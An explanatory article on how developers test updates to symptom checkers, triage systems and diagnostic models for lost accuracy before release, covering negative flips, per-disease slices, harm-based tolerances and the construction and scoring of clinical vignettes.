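# Testing updates to diagnostic and triage software for lost accuracy before release

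## What an update can break, and what a release test has to decide

Diagnostic and triage software takes in information about a patient, such as symptoms, a medical record or a scan, and returns a list of possible diseases, a level of urgency or a risk score. Its users include patients at home as well as call handlers, nurses and doctors. Developers update it often, and a new version that gets more cases right on average can still be worse at recognising a particular disease. A loss of performance caused by an update, whether overall or for one condition, is called a regression. To check for regressions before release, developers run the version in use (the incumbent) and its proposed replacement (the candidate) on cases with known answers, then decide whether to release the candidate.

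A symptom checker is a website or app that interviews a patient and then lists several possible causes. The user enters an age, a sex and a main complaint, then answers questions about further symptoms and medical history. *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers* (Nishibayashi, Kanazawa and Yamada, 2025) formally describes this process for the checker made by Ubie, the authors' employer. Each answer marks a symptom as present, absent or unknown. An interview collects a subset of what the patient could have reported, and the program uses it to rank the causes it covers. It shows the top K causes, where K is a fixed number, set to eight in the paper's tests.

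Triage tools assign an urgency and do not have to name a disease. NHS Pathways, a rule-based system, supports England's NHS 111 service and half of the country's ambulance services. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) reports in *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* that the system handles over 15 million calls a year, taken by trained call handlers without a clinical qualification. Other diagnostic models score an image or a record without an interview. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of machine learning in hospitals, gives the examples of warning early of sepsis from patient records and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays.

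Updates to these tools are routine. NHS Pathways' *2025 archived clinical release notes* list five releases between December 2024 and December 2025, about one every three months.

### How a change reaches a disease nobody meant to touch

The simplest case is adding a disease to software that shows a fixed number of causes. Suppose a symptom checker shows eight, and ranks lupus eighth for a woman with fever, joint pain and a rash. The developers add adult-onset Still's disease, which shares all three symptoms and ranks fifth for this patient. Lupus drops to ninth and off the screen, although its entry and score haven't changed. If the scores are probabilities that add up to one, the score for lupus falls too.

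Adding symptoms to the program can do similar damage by changing the interview. If the program stops after 20 questions, a new question pushes out an old one, which may have been the only one that separated two diseases. Changing the order of questions has the same effect in a checker that chooses each question based on earlier answers. The patient has the same illness and would give the same answers, but the interview takes a different path and ends before asking about the decisive symptom.

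Retraining a model on newer or larger data can cause damage that is harder to see. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numerical weights, and training adjusts those weights to reduce the total error over all cases. A disease with 30 cases among 100,000 contributes very little to that total, so the new model can miss half of them and still have a lower error than the old one. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports negative flips, which are cases that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, after developers add training data or whole new classes. Blending the weights of the old and new models cut these flips by up to a factor of three and kept the gain in accuracy, so many of the losses were avoidable.

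Chance alone can produce negative flips. Training usually starts from random weights, and *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites experiments in which two models that differed only in their starting weights showed a significant number of negative flips. A developer who retrains on identical data may therefore get a model that fails on cases the old one got right. For models that rank patients by clinical risk, *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) measures how many of the old model's correct rankings a new model preserves. It found that standard development rarely produced an update that preserved nearly all of them.

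*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that replacing a model with a network of a different architecture can lower the error on the same test cases and still cause failures on patients the old model got right. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, describes an ordinary version update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans. When both versions analysed the same scans, their nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to alter the follow-up. The audit compared the versions with each other, so it does not show which was right.

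Rule-based tools have no model weights, but an edit to their medical content can still affect more patients than its author had in mind. In September 2025 NHS Pathways (2025) widened the rule that sends the most urgent ambulance response to a suspected asthma attack. The old rule required known asthma, drowsiness and a deathly colour together. The new one requires known asthma, fighting for breath, and either a deathly colour or confusion, agitation or drowsiness. More patients should qualify, but the published wording excludes some who met the old rule. A patient with known asthma who is drowsy and has a deathly colour, but is too exhausted to fight for breath, would no longer qualify unless identified through another question.

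The same release limited two ectopic pregnancy questions, about fainting and blacking out, to females aged 12 to 55 who are pregnant or unsure. A woman who wrongly believes she is not pregnant is no longer asked them. For unexplained bruising, the answer "not sure" to a question about new marks under the skin now counts as "no". In June 2026 NHS Pathways (2026) gave less urgent outcomes to some painless skin lumps to ease demand on primary care. That change applies whether the cause of the lump is common or rare. The release notes contain no evidence that any of these edits did harm. A release test should examine how changes like these affect rarer conditions.

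The smallest update may change only the decision threshold, which is the score above which the tool flags a patient. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the tool miss more patients who have the disease, especially for diseases whose patients tend to score just above the old value. Retraining the model can have the same effect even if the threshold stays the same, because the new scores may run higher or lower than before.

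### Recalls that followed from changes

The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) covers 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. The agency attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software, and traced 192 of those (79%) to defects that manufacturers introduced when they changed the software after its initial production and distribution.

The 79% is a share of software recalls, or about 6% of all the recalls. It is not the chance that an update does harm, because the FDA did not count the updates that caused no trouble. The devices also date from the 1990s, long before today's machine-learning models. A recall happens only if somebody notices the fault, and people are more likely to notice a crash than a slight rise in missed cases of a rare disease.

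Newer figures are much lower, but they measure something different. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted recalls by recorded root cause. Causes related to a change accounted for 11 of 162 recalls of AI devices (7%) and for 5% of recalls of software-related devices. The 7% is better read as a lower bound, because 68 of the 162 recalls were labelled "software design", which doesn't show whether an update introduced the fault, and another 37 were still under investigation.

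In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) followed 373 devices through more than 10,000 approved modifications. Each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The study is only weak evidence about diagnostic software, because most of the modifications concerned manufacturing and heavy use of a device could increase both its modifications and its recalls. After any change, however small, the FDA wants the developer to work out the effect on the whole system and retest unchanged but vulnerable parts.

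### Counting right and wrong answers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 emergency patients, 50 have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A tool flags 80 patients, 40 of whom have a clot.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags | 40 of 50 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag | 910 of 950 = 96% |
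| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of flags that are right | 40 of 80 = 50% |

Moving the threshold improves some of these measures and worsens others. If the developer lowers it until the tool flags 120 patients and catches 45 of the clots, sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity falls to 92% and precision to 38%. Precision also depends on how common the disease is. With 5 clots per 1,000 patients instead of 50, and the original sensitivity and specificity, only about 9% of the flags would be correct. A test set with a much higher share of rare-disease cases than the tool will see in use therefore makes its precision look far better than it will be.

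For tools that produce a list, the counterpart of sensitivity is top-K recall, the share of cases of a disease in which that disease appears among the K suggestions. If a checker includes lupus in its eight suggestions in 15 of 20 lupus cases, its top-8 recall for lupus is 75%. Nishibayashi and colleagues reran a past update to Ubie's checker and found that top-8 recall for lupus had fallen by 37 percentage points.

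An overall average can hide a fall like that, so developers also score slices, which are groups of cases judged separately, such as all patients with one disease or in one age group. Suppose a candidate names the right disease in 8,200 of 10,000 test cases, against 8,000 for the incumbent, but drops from 15 of 20 to 8 of 20 in the lupus slice. Those seven lost cases lower overall accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, so it still rises by two points.

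Results from small slices are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a share *p* measured on *n* cases, a common approximation is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 40 clots found out of 50 give an interval from 69% to 91%. For 8 out of 10, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, and a better method, the Wilson interval, gives 49% to 94%. At a sensitivity near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, a developer needs about 100 cases of a disease to narrow the interval to ten percentage points either side of the estimate, and few developers have that many confirmed cases of a rare disease.

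### Release, reject or gather more evidence

Once the results are in, the developer can release the candidate, reject it or gather more evidence. Rejecting it or waiting for more evidence leaves patients with the incumbent, which carries its own risk. Models that read medical images deteriorate as scanners, settings and patient populations change, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), so an incumbent that passed its tests three years ago may no longer perform as well as it did then.

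The developer can go wrong by releasing a harmful update or by blocking a useful one. A harmful update mostly hurts patients with the affected disease, who may be diagnosed late or assigned the wrong level of urgency and cannot know that the previous version would have caught their illness. If the update instead produces more false alarms, it burdens staff, and Khattak and colleagues warn that the resulting alarm fatigue can worsen outcomes. An update also harms clinicians when it makes the tool fail on cases they had learned to trust it with.

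Blocking a better update harms the patients it would have helped. Nobody can identify those patients afterwards, and no recall or complaint records the loss. Blocking also delays the developer and wastes its work, but a developer who fears blame for a bad release more than a missed benefit that nobody sees will tend to block too many updates, although commercial pressure to release counters that tendency.

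University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center uses an AI tool to score calcium in the coronary arteries, a sign of heart disease, on CT scans taken for lung cancer screening. The vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4, which it advertised as better at detecting stents. Carey, in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, reports that researchers ran both versions on 110 scans. Version 1.4 found eight of ten known stents, while version 1.3 found none. But in patients without stents, the mean calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5 with the new version, and 18 cases moved from moderate to minimal.

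The lower scores may not be errors, even though the researchers describe calcium as "underestimated". They compared the new scores with the old ones and with the preferences of radiologists, who favoured version 1.3 in 58.2% of cases, according to Carey in *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*. Neither is an independent measurement of calcium. Still, a release test limited to stents would have passed this update, and a rule against any change in calcium scores would have blocked a real improvement in stent detection. The hospital discovered the shift after the update had gone live, when going back to version 1.3 meant negotiating with the vendor.

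A rule that rejects any candidate that does worse on any disease is unworkable when slices are small. Suppose a checker covers 200 diseases, with 20 test cases for each, and a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent on all of them. If each case has a 10% chance of going from right to wrong and a 10% chance of going from wrong to right, about 80 of the 200 diseases will show a fall by luck alone, and the rule will block a harmless update practically every time. The rule can also miss a real loss. If a disease truly loses 15 points of recall, because 20% of its cases go from right to wrong and 5% go the other way, a test on 20 cases will show no fall about 12% of the time. Developers therefore need to set a tolerance, the largest loss they will accept on a slice, before they see the results.

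## Deciding in advance what counts as a regression

Along with the tolerances, the developer should write down in advance which slices to judge, how to measure performance on each and which conditions may not get worse at all. A developer who has already seen the results can choose a tolerance just wide enough for the candidate to pass, or argue that the one disease on which accuracy fell doesn't matter. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, an article on removing patients' data from trained models, calls for similar precautions whenever a clinical model changes, including a record of what changed and why, checks on subgroups and a body accountable for approving the change. It also calls for setting limits beforehand for a non-inferiority test, which passes a candidate only if the data rule out a loss larger than the tolerance.

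### Slices and measures

The obvious slices are diseases, levels of urgency, and groups of patients by age and sex. The developer also adds slices for whatever the update is likely to disturb, such as lupus and other diseases with the same symptoms when Still's disease is added to a symptom checker, or patients too exhausted to fight for breath in the case of the change to NHS Pathways' asthma rule. Because many small slices produce many false alarms, a developer might let only a few dozen block a release and have a clinician read the results for the rest.

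The measure should reflect what a patient loses when the tool is wrong. In an emergency, whether the tool sends the patient to emergency care matters more than whether it names the disease. For a rare chronic disease, top-K recall is more useful, because the tool helps mainly by suggesting a diagnosis that the patient and doctor had not considered.

A good diagnosis score does not guarantee good triage. Schmieding tested apps on written cases in 2020 (*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*). The apps put the right disease first in 234 evaluations but gave the wrong urgency in 88 of those (38%).

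The developer also has to choose which reference diagnoses to use. Doctors have changed how they classify heart failure, as *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* points out, so labels from ten years ago may no longer match current definitions. A candidate that follows the new definitions would appear to lose accuracy on cases labelled under the old ones.

### Setting tolerances by harm

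Developers can base the tolerance on the harm that a missed case causes. If a developer will accept an extra risk *a* of serious harm for a patient who has the disease and uses the tool, and a single miss causes such harm with probability *h*, then the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity is *a* / *h*. The table uses *a* = 0.5 percentage points. All its numbers are invented for illustration, and clinicians would have to supply real ones.

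| Condition | Measure | Chance that a miss causes serious harm | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial meningitis (emergency) | Share of cases sent to emergency care | 25% | Fall of 2 points |
| Fabry disease, an inherited disorder that slowly damages the kidneys and heart (chronic, rare) | Top-8 recall | 5% | Fall of 10 points |
| Common cold (self-limiting) | Share of cases sent to urgent or emergency care | Close to zero | Rise of 5 points |

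The formula sets no useful limit for colds, because failing to recognise a cold hardly ever hurts anyone. The harm comes from sending people to a clinic unnecessarily. If 100,000 people with colds use the tool in a year, a rise of five percentage points in the share sent to a clinic means 5,000 more unnecessary visits, so the limit depends on how many extra visits the health service can handle.

The formula measures harm per patient. If the developer instead limited total harm across all users, patients with rare diseases would lose almost all protection. Suppose ten people with undiagnosed Fabry disease use the tool each year. Even if the candidate missed all ten, the expected number of serious harms would be 0.5, so the candidate would still pass under a limit of one a year.

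The weak point is *h*, which is usually a guess. If the true figure for meningitis is between 10% and 50%, the tolerance could be between five percentage points and one. A cautious developer uses the smallest tolerance in the range for emergencies, although showing that a loss is smaller than one or two points takes hundreds of cases or more. Small permitted losses can also add up over successive releases.

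Some conditions may be too dangerous for any loss of accuracy to be acceptable. A developer can enforce that rule on individual cases but not on overall sensitivity, because no finite set of cases can rule out a very small fall. For meningitis, clinicians might write ten textbook presentations, and the developer would hold back any candidate that fails one until a clinician has reviewed the failure. The list has to stay short and unambiguous. With 50 such cases, each with a 1% chance of failing for reasons that don't matter, the rule would hold back about 39% of harmless updates.

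### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, which can delay treatment for a heart attack. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than needed, which fills emergency departments and worries people with minor illnesses. An accuracy score counts each as one error, so an update can replace one kind with the other without changing the score.

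Symptom checkers as a group seem to have been about as accurate in 2020 as in 2015. In 2015 Semigran and colleagues tested them on 45 clinical vignettes, 15 each for emergencies, problems that needed non-emergency care and problems that patients could treat themselves. Schmieding repeated the test in 2020 with the same vignettes and correct answers. Among apps that could recommend self-care (11 in 2015 and 17 in 2020), median accuracy was 59.5% in both years. The table pools all the evaluations of these apps.

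| Correct level | Right advice, 2015 → 2020 | Under-triage, 2015 → 2020 | Over-triage, 2015 → 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 79% → 57% | 21% → 43% | not possible |
| Non-emergency | 58% → 72% | 10% → 16% | 32% → 13% |
| Self-care | 46% → 46% | not possible | 54% → 54% |

The 2020 apps missed emergencies twice as often as the 2015 apps, but gave better advice on non-emergencies, which offset the loss. In most of the missed emergencies, the apps still advised seeing a doctor. They advised staying at home in only 3% of emergencies, compared with 4% in 2015. Advice on self-care cases also improved in a way that isn't visible in the self-care row. The share of these cases that apps sent to emergency care fell from 18% to 3%, while the share sent to non-emergency care rose. To catch shifts like these, a developer needs a limit for each kind of error at each level of urgency.

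The problem is even clearer when the advice is reduced to a choice between emergency care and anything else. The median app's accuracy on that choice rose slightly, from 78.6% to 80%, while its sensitivity to emergencies fell from 85.7% to 51.9%. Two thirds of the vignettes were not emergencies, and specificity on those rose from 82.1% to 93.3%.

The study does not show that updates caused the decline. Only eight apps were tested in both years, and five of them became more accurate overall. The 2020 test also left out apps with few downloads or poor reviews, and one person without clinical training entered all the cases. The vignettes had been public for five years, so developers could have tuned their apps to them, which would inflate the 2020 results.

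### Negative flips

Comparing total accuracy before and after an update shows how much accuracy changed but not how many individual answers changed. A negative flip is a case the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test cases. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a small gain can result from many new errors offset by slightly more corrections.

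In this invented example, two versions of a triage tool assess the same 1,000 vignettes.

| Correct level | Cases | Incumbent right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 200 | 170 | 24 | 6 | 152 |
| Non-emergency | 500 | 330 | 20 | 50 | 360 |
| Self-care | 300 | 200 | 16 | 34 | 218 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 60 | 90 | 730 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, but the updated version gets 60 cases wrong that the current version got right, a negative flip rate of 6%. Of those 60 cases, 24 are emergencies, and sensitivity to emergencies falls from 85% to 76%.

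Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which here gives 60 out of 700, or 8.6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses this definition. A developer has to say which definition a limit uses, because the two can give very different rates. When Sheng and Lu compared two versions of the language model Qwen on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the new version got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong. That is a regression rate of 29% by their definition and 12% by Yan's.

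Researchers have long known about negative flips in image and text models. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5%. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found a language-model update whose negative flip rate was about eight times its gain in accuracy.

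The newer results suggest that the problem persists even when the improvement is large. On the same exam, an update to Google's Gemma gained 14 points but got wrong a quarter of the questions the old version had answered correctly. The models that Sheng and Lu tested were small, and none was a medical tool. Flips on the exam were most common where the old model had been unsure, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses.

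Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single run is a poor way to count flips. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Meta's Llama each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The model got better on 11% of the questions and worse on 10%, in both cases by more than run-to-run variation could explain. A single run of each version missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. For a tool built on a language model, the developer should decide in advance how many times to run each case and how large a drop in the share of right answers counts as a flip.

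### When users have learned what to trust

Unlike a patient who uses a symptom checker once, a nurse or doctor who uses a tool every day learns where it tends to be wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who has learned to trust a readmission model on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but the new model's errors fall on the elderly. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps following the new model's advice.

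Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how updating an AI adviser affects the people who rely on it. Paid workers judged 150 objects with the adviser's help. They earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, but could avoid the risk by giving up the reward. Halfway through, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced no new kinds of error, workers did better than before. When it introduced errors on objects where the adviser had previously been reliable, they did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to relearn the adviser's weaknesses.

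The researchers designed the game so that nobody could become an expert at the task itself. Doctors have their own knowledge of the patient and may notice bad advice, but they may see too few cases of a disease to learn how the tool handles it. The experiment is a reason to warn clinicians about new errors, but developers can't use it to determine how many are too many.

To measure the disruption, Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps. It equals one minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu define it. In one of the Bansal group's experiments, a model that predicted deaths in hospital improved when its training set grew from 200 to 5,000 examples, but the new version kept only 40% of the old one's correct answers.

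The score needs a decision threshold, which is awkward for a tool that ranks patients so that staff can see the sickest first. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* therefore counts pairs of patients, one who had the outcome (such as death in hospital) and one who did not. A version ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome. Rank-based compatibility is

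*C*ᴿ = (pairs that both versions rank correctly) / (pairs that the incumbent ranks correctly).

A group of 11 patients, five of whom had the outcome, gives 30 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. If the incumbent ranks 26 pairs correctly and the candidate ranks 28 correctly, including 25 of the original 26, then *C*ᴿ is 25/26, or 0.96.

A *C*ᴿ of 0.96 may be less good than it sounds, because the lowest possible score can be well above zero. The minimum depends on each model's AUROC, the share of all pairs it ranks correctly, which is a common measure of how well a risk model separates patients. When the candidate's AUROC is at least as high as the incumbent's, *C*ᴿ cannot fall below (AUROC of incumbent + AUROC of candidate − 1) / AUROC of incumbent. Two models with an AUROC of 0.80 must therefore score at least 0.75, however differently they behave. Nobody has established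 what counts as a good score, and the paper included no study of users. It recommends the rank-based measure for tools that order patients and the threshold-based one for tools that send alerts.

### The case against forbidding negative flips

A rule that a candidate make no new errors at all would reject almost every real improvement, although, as Yan and colleagues note, an exact copy of the incumbent would pass. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, also describe a trade-off in which a new model loses more accuracy the more closely it has to match the old one. Xie and colleagues first required zero flips, then relaxed the requirement to a fixed allowance because they could not guarantee zero during training.

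Avoiding flips often reduces accuracy less than the objection implies, at least at first. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but the trade-off became more evident as they pushed compatibility higher. In the hospital mortality study, training for rank-based compatibility raised *C*ᴿ from 0.947 to 0.966 with no significant change in AUROC. *MUSCLE* (2024) cut negative flips by about 40% in two language-model updates, but by only 1–5% where the new model was far stronger than the old one.

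In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) added new categories to an image classifier, the situation closest to adding diseases to a diagnostic tool. Ordinary training raised the error on the old categories from 25.6% to 28.4%. Their method gives the old categories extra protection during training and learns from both the old model and an ordinary new one. It reduced that error to 24.7% and the negative flip rate from 9.2% to 6.1%, with no loss of overall accuracy. The images showed everyday objects, so a medical developer would have to confirm the effect on its own data. Still, a developer whose candidate fails on a rare disease has reason to try retraining it before arguing for a wider tolerance.

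The remaining flips can be weighted by the harm they do. In the triage example above, suppose that an error on an emergency is ten times as bad as an error on a self-care case, and an error on a non-emergency is twice as bad. The 60 negative flips then add 24 × 10 + 20 × 2 + 16 = 296 units of harm, while the 90 positive flips remove only 6 × 10 + 50 × 2 + 34 = 194. The candidate does net harm even though it is more accurate. It would reduce harm only if an error on an emergency were less than about 4.3 times as bad as one on a self-care case, and few clinicians would put it that low.

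If negative and positive flips in a slice have equal weight, only the net change in that slice affects the result. That is reasonable for patients who use a tool once, since a new error harms one patient as much as a corrected error helps another. A new error deserves extra weight when clinicians rely on the tool daily, because they may not expect it. The separate tolerances must still apply whatever the weights, or a large gain on colds could offset missed cases of meningitis.

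Using both versions may not avoid the choice. Sheng and Lu used the old model for the tenth of questions that looked most likely to flip. In three trials this changed accuracy by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The old model limited the gain by bringing back errors that the new one had fixed.

### Losses outside the planned slices

A list of slices covers only the losses that somebody thought of. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, found a loss that most lists would leave out. They simulated adding laboratory results to an emergency department model that flags the 20% of patients who seem most likely to need admission. Three hours after arrival, only some patients have results. After the update, the model flagged more of the admitted patients overall, but among those without laboratory results it flagged only 4.2%, against 18.8% for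 a model retrained on the old kinds of data. At a second hospital the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

The list has a fixed number of places, so patients with laboratory results who moved up displaced patients without them. Slicing by age, sex, race or insurer would not have isolated the problem, because each of those groups mixes tested and untested patients, and the untested patients were worse off in every group. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results reversed most or all of the loss with almost no drawback, so the main difficulty was identifying the affected group.

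Past updates may be a poor guide to where the next loss will appear. Cacioli found that the Llama update made the model worse at physics, while an update to Qwen made it worse at law, and the questions that changed in one family were largely unrelated to those that changed in the other. After the planned comparison, the developer should therefore read the negative flips for anything they share, such as a missing test result, an unusual complaint or a particular way of describing pain.

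A pattern found in such a search may be a coincidence, since anyone who looks through enough cases will find one. Siddappa and colleagues noticed the loss while exploring their results. They then wrote it down as a prediction and tested it on a different outcome and at the second hospital, where it held. A developer can do the same with fresh cases before deciding on the release, and add the slice to the list for the next update.

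## Building the set of test cases

After listing the slices, the developer needs cases for each one. A test case contains what the tool would learn about a patient, such as interview answers, and the reference diagnosis, which counts as correct. Clinicians can write cases, or the developer can take them from published case reports, patient records or users who report their doctor's diagnosis. Programs can also generate cases from databases of diseases and symptoms. Every source leaves out some patients, so most test sets have to combine several.

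### Cases written by clinicians

To write a clinical vignette, a clinician chooses a disease and composes a short history of a patient who has it. That disease is the reference diagnosis. The developer can request cases of any disease, including ones no user has reported, but producing them takes clinicians' time. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* (Hammoud, 2024) describes how Hammoud's symptom-checker company, Avey, built a public set of 400 vignettes. Three Avey doctors compiled the cases from exam material and medical websites, and seven outside doctors reviewed them. A case entered the set once five of the seven had accepted it, so the set needed at least 2,000 approvals, which took about seven weeks to collect.

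Even this set covers each disease thinly. Nishibayashi and colleagues counted 254 diseases in it and no more than five vignettes for any of them (Hammoud's own breakdown by body system adds up to 266 diseases). The average is about 1.6 vignettes per disease, and dermatology has 12 vignettes for 12 diseases. Accuracy on a disease with one vignette can only be 0% or 100%. The set is therefore useful for comparing the overall accuracy of symptom checkers, but not for detecting whether an update made one of them somewhat worse at recognising a particular disease. Providing 100 vignettes for each of the 254 diseases would require 25,400 vignettes and, under the same rule, at least 127,000 approvals. At ten minutes per approval, that would take more than 21,000 hours of doctors' time.

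Writers can also run out of distinct cases. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, which tested a checker for reproductive health, stopped at 24 vignettes for each of three conditions because typical presentations would have begun to repeat. It deliberately included borderline presentations, which vignettes often lack. Someone who writes a vignette starting from a diagnosis of lupus will probably mention the facial rash, but some patients with lupus have only tiredness and sore joints. A set of textbook cases overstates accuracy. It can also miss a regression, because an update is most likely to fail on patients whose condition the current version only just recognised.

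The people who tune the model should not write its test cases. Avey's doctors added findings that they expected symptom checkers to ask about, and they presumably knew their own checker's questions best. Avey then put the right disease first more often than any of five competitors. Outside doctors had approved the cases and entered them into the apps, and Hammoud published the cases and results, so anyone can check the work. The cases may still have suited Avey better than its rivals. Cases written by a model's own team tend to favour the current version over an update, because they may not contain answers to new questions that the update asks. The reproductive-health study used separate groups of outside general practitioners (GPs) to write, enter and classify its cases.

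The developer also needs a rule for cases that produce no diagnosis. In Hammoud's results, one of the competitors, Babylon, gave none for 351 of the 400 vignettes, and another, K Health, refused 35 because the patient was under 18. The developer can exclude children beforehand if the tool is not meant for them. Any other case without a result should count as wrong, or a candidate that crashes on difficult patients will look more accurate than it is.

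### When doctors disagree about the answer

El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, examined how far a score depends on the people who write, answer and enter the vignettes. GPs affiliated with the RCGP wrote 139 vignettes across 18 areas of medicine, each with three possible diagnoses and one of three levels of urgency: self-care, primary care or urgent care. Three other GPs answered the vignettes without seeing the original answers, and the researchers merged the two sets of answers into a third. Six people without medical training then each entered every vignette into Healthily's symptom checker, for a total of 834 runs.

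The doctors often disagreed. The original writers had marked 32 vignettes as urgent, while the three GPs marked 45, 38 and 83. Part of the gap came from the instructions, because the writers based urgency on the most likely diagnosis and the GPs on the most severe one they had listed. Agreement on the first diagnosis was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

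The tool's accuracy was higher when it was scored against the merged answers instead of the original ones, rising from 37.4% to 41.2% on the first diagnosis and from 43.3% to 61.9% on urgency. The increase on urgency is hard to interpret because the number of runs recorded as giving no advice on urgency also fell, from 127 to 14. A difference in how the researchers coded missing advice may therefore explain much of it.

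Results also depended on who entered the case. Agreement among the six testers on the tool's triage advice had a kappa of 0.48, and only 0.29 for urgent cases. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* that this variation may make accuracy alone an unreliable measure, since vignette studies use few testers. Most of these researchers work for Healthily.

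El-Osta and colleagues concluded that vignettes are largely unsuitable for benchmarking symptom checkers and recommended studies with real patients. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a study of one tool, funded by the tool's maker. El-Osta also co-wrote *Online Symptom Checkers* (Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2022), which recommends a standard for evaluating these tools with vignettes. The two positions are compatible if the problem is how researchers currently write and score vignettes.

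A developer comparing two versions can avoid some of these problems by storing one set of answers for each patient and giving it to both versions. It then makes no difference who types in the answers, unless the candidate asks a new question. Errors in the reference answers still matter. If the reference answer for a patient is "urgent care" but most doctors would send that patient to a GP, the test will count a negative flip when the candidate corrects the incumbent's excess caution.

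From 2019 to 2023, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the World Health Organization ran a group that designed a common benchmark for symptom checkers. Its final report, ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on Symptom assessment (TG-Symptom)* (2023), cites a study in which six experienced physicians all agreed on the urgency of only 35% of vignettes. To handle such disagreement, the report proposes accepting a range of urgency levels and classing advice above that range as safe but overcautious. It also proposes weighting diagnoses by doctors' votes. If three of four doctors choose disease A and one chooses B, a tool that lists only A scores 75% on that case. The doctors can also discuss the case until they agree, which gives a single answer but hides how uncertain it was. All three methods take more of the doctors' time per case,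 leaving less for writing new cases.

The group's format for a test case also records the disease the patient has separately from the one a tool could reasonably put first. ITU gives the example of a fairly young patient who is having a heart attack, but whose symptoms would lead a doctor to estimate a 75% chance of a panic attack and a 15% chance of a heart attack. Other fields are for diseases the tool should also list so that a doctor can rule them out, and for impossible ones, such as a disease of the other sex. A developer could use these fields to accept "panic attack" in first place, as long as the tool also lists a heart attack and advises emergency care.

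Reviewers who can see the proposed diagnosis may accept it without noticing that the vignette fits something else equally well. When three other experienced doctors diagnosed Hammoud's vignettes without seeing the answers, they put the reference diagnosis first in 49.7%, 61.3% and 72.5% of cases. Some of their disagreements with the reference diagnosis will be mistakes, and others will come from ambiguous vignettes. Asking a few doctors to diagnose each case blind shows the developer which cases need another look.

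Researchers also disagree about who should enter the cases. Hammoud prefers doctors, because a symptom checker may ask questions that the vignette doesn't answer, and a doctor can supply sensible answers. A review of earlier studies, *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, warns that patients may describe their symptoms differently from clinicians, and Schmieding adds that vignette studies may overstate accuracy for that reason. Doctors' answers are enough to test a change to the medical model, but if the developer has reworded the questions, people without medical training need to try them.

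### Published case reports and patient records

Case reports cost little, and specialists have usually confirmed the diagnosis with tests. But journals mostly publish unusual cases. Nishibayashi and colleagues point out that such reports don't represent the typical patient, whom an update is most likely to affect.

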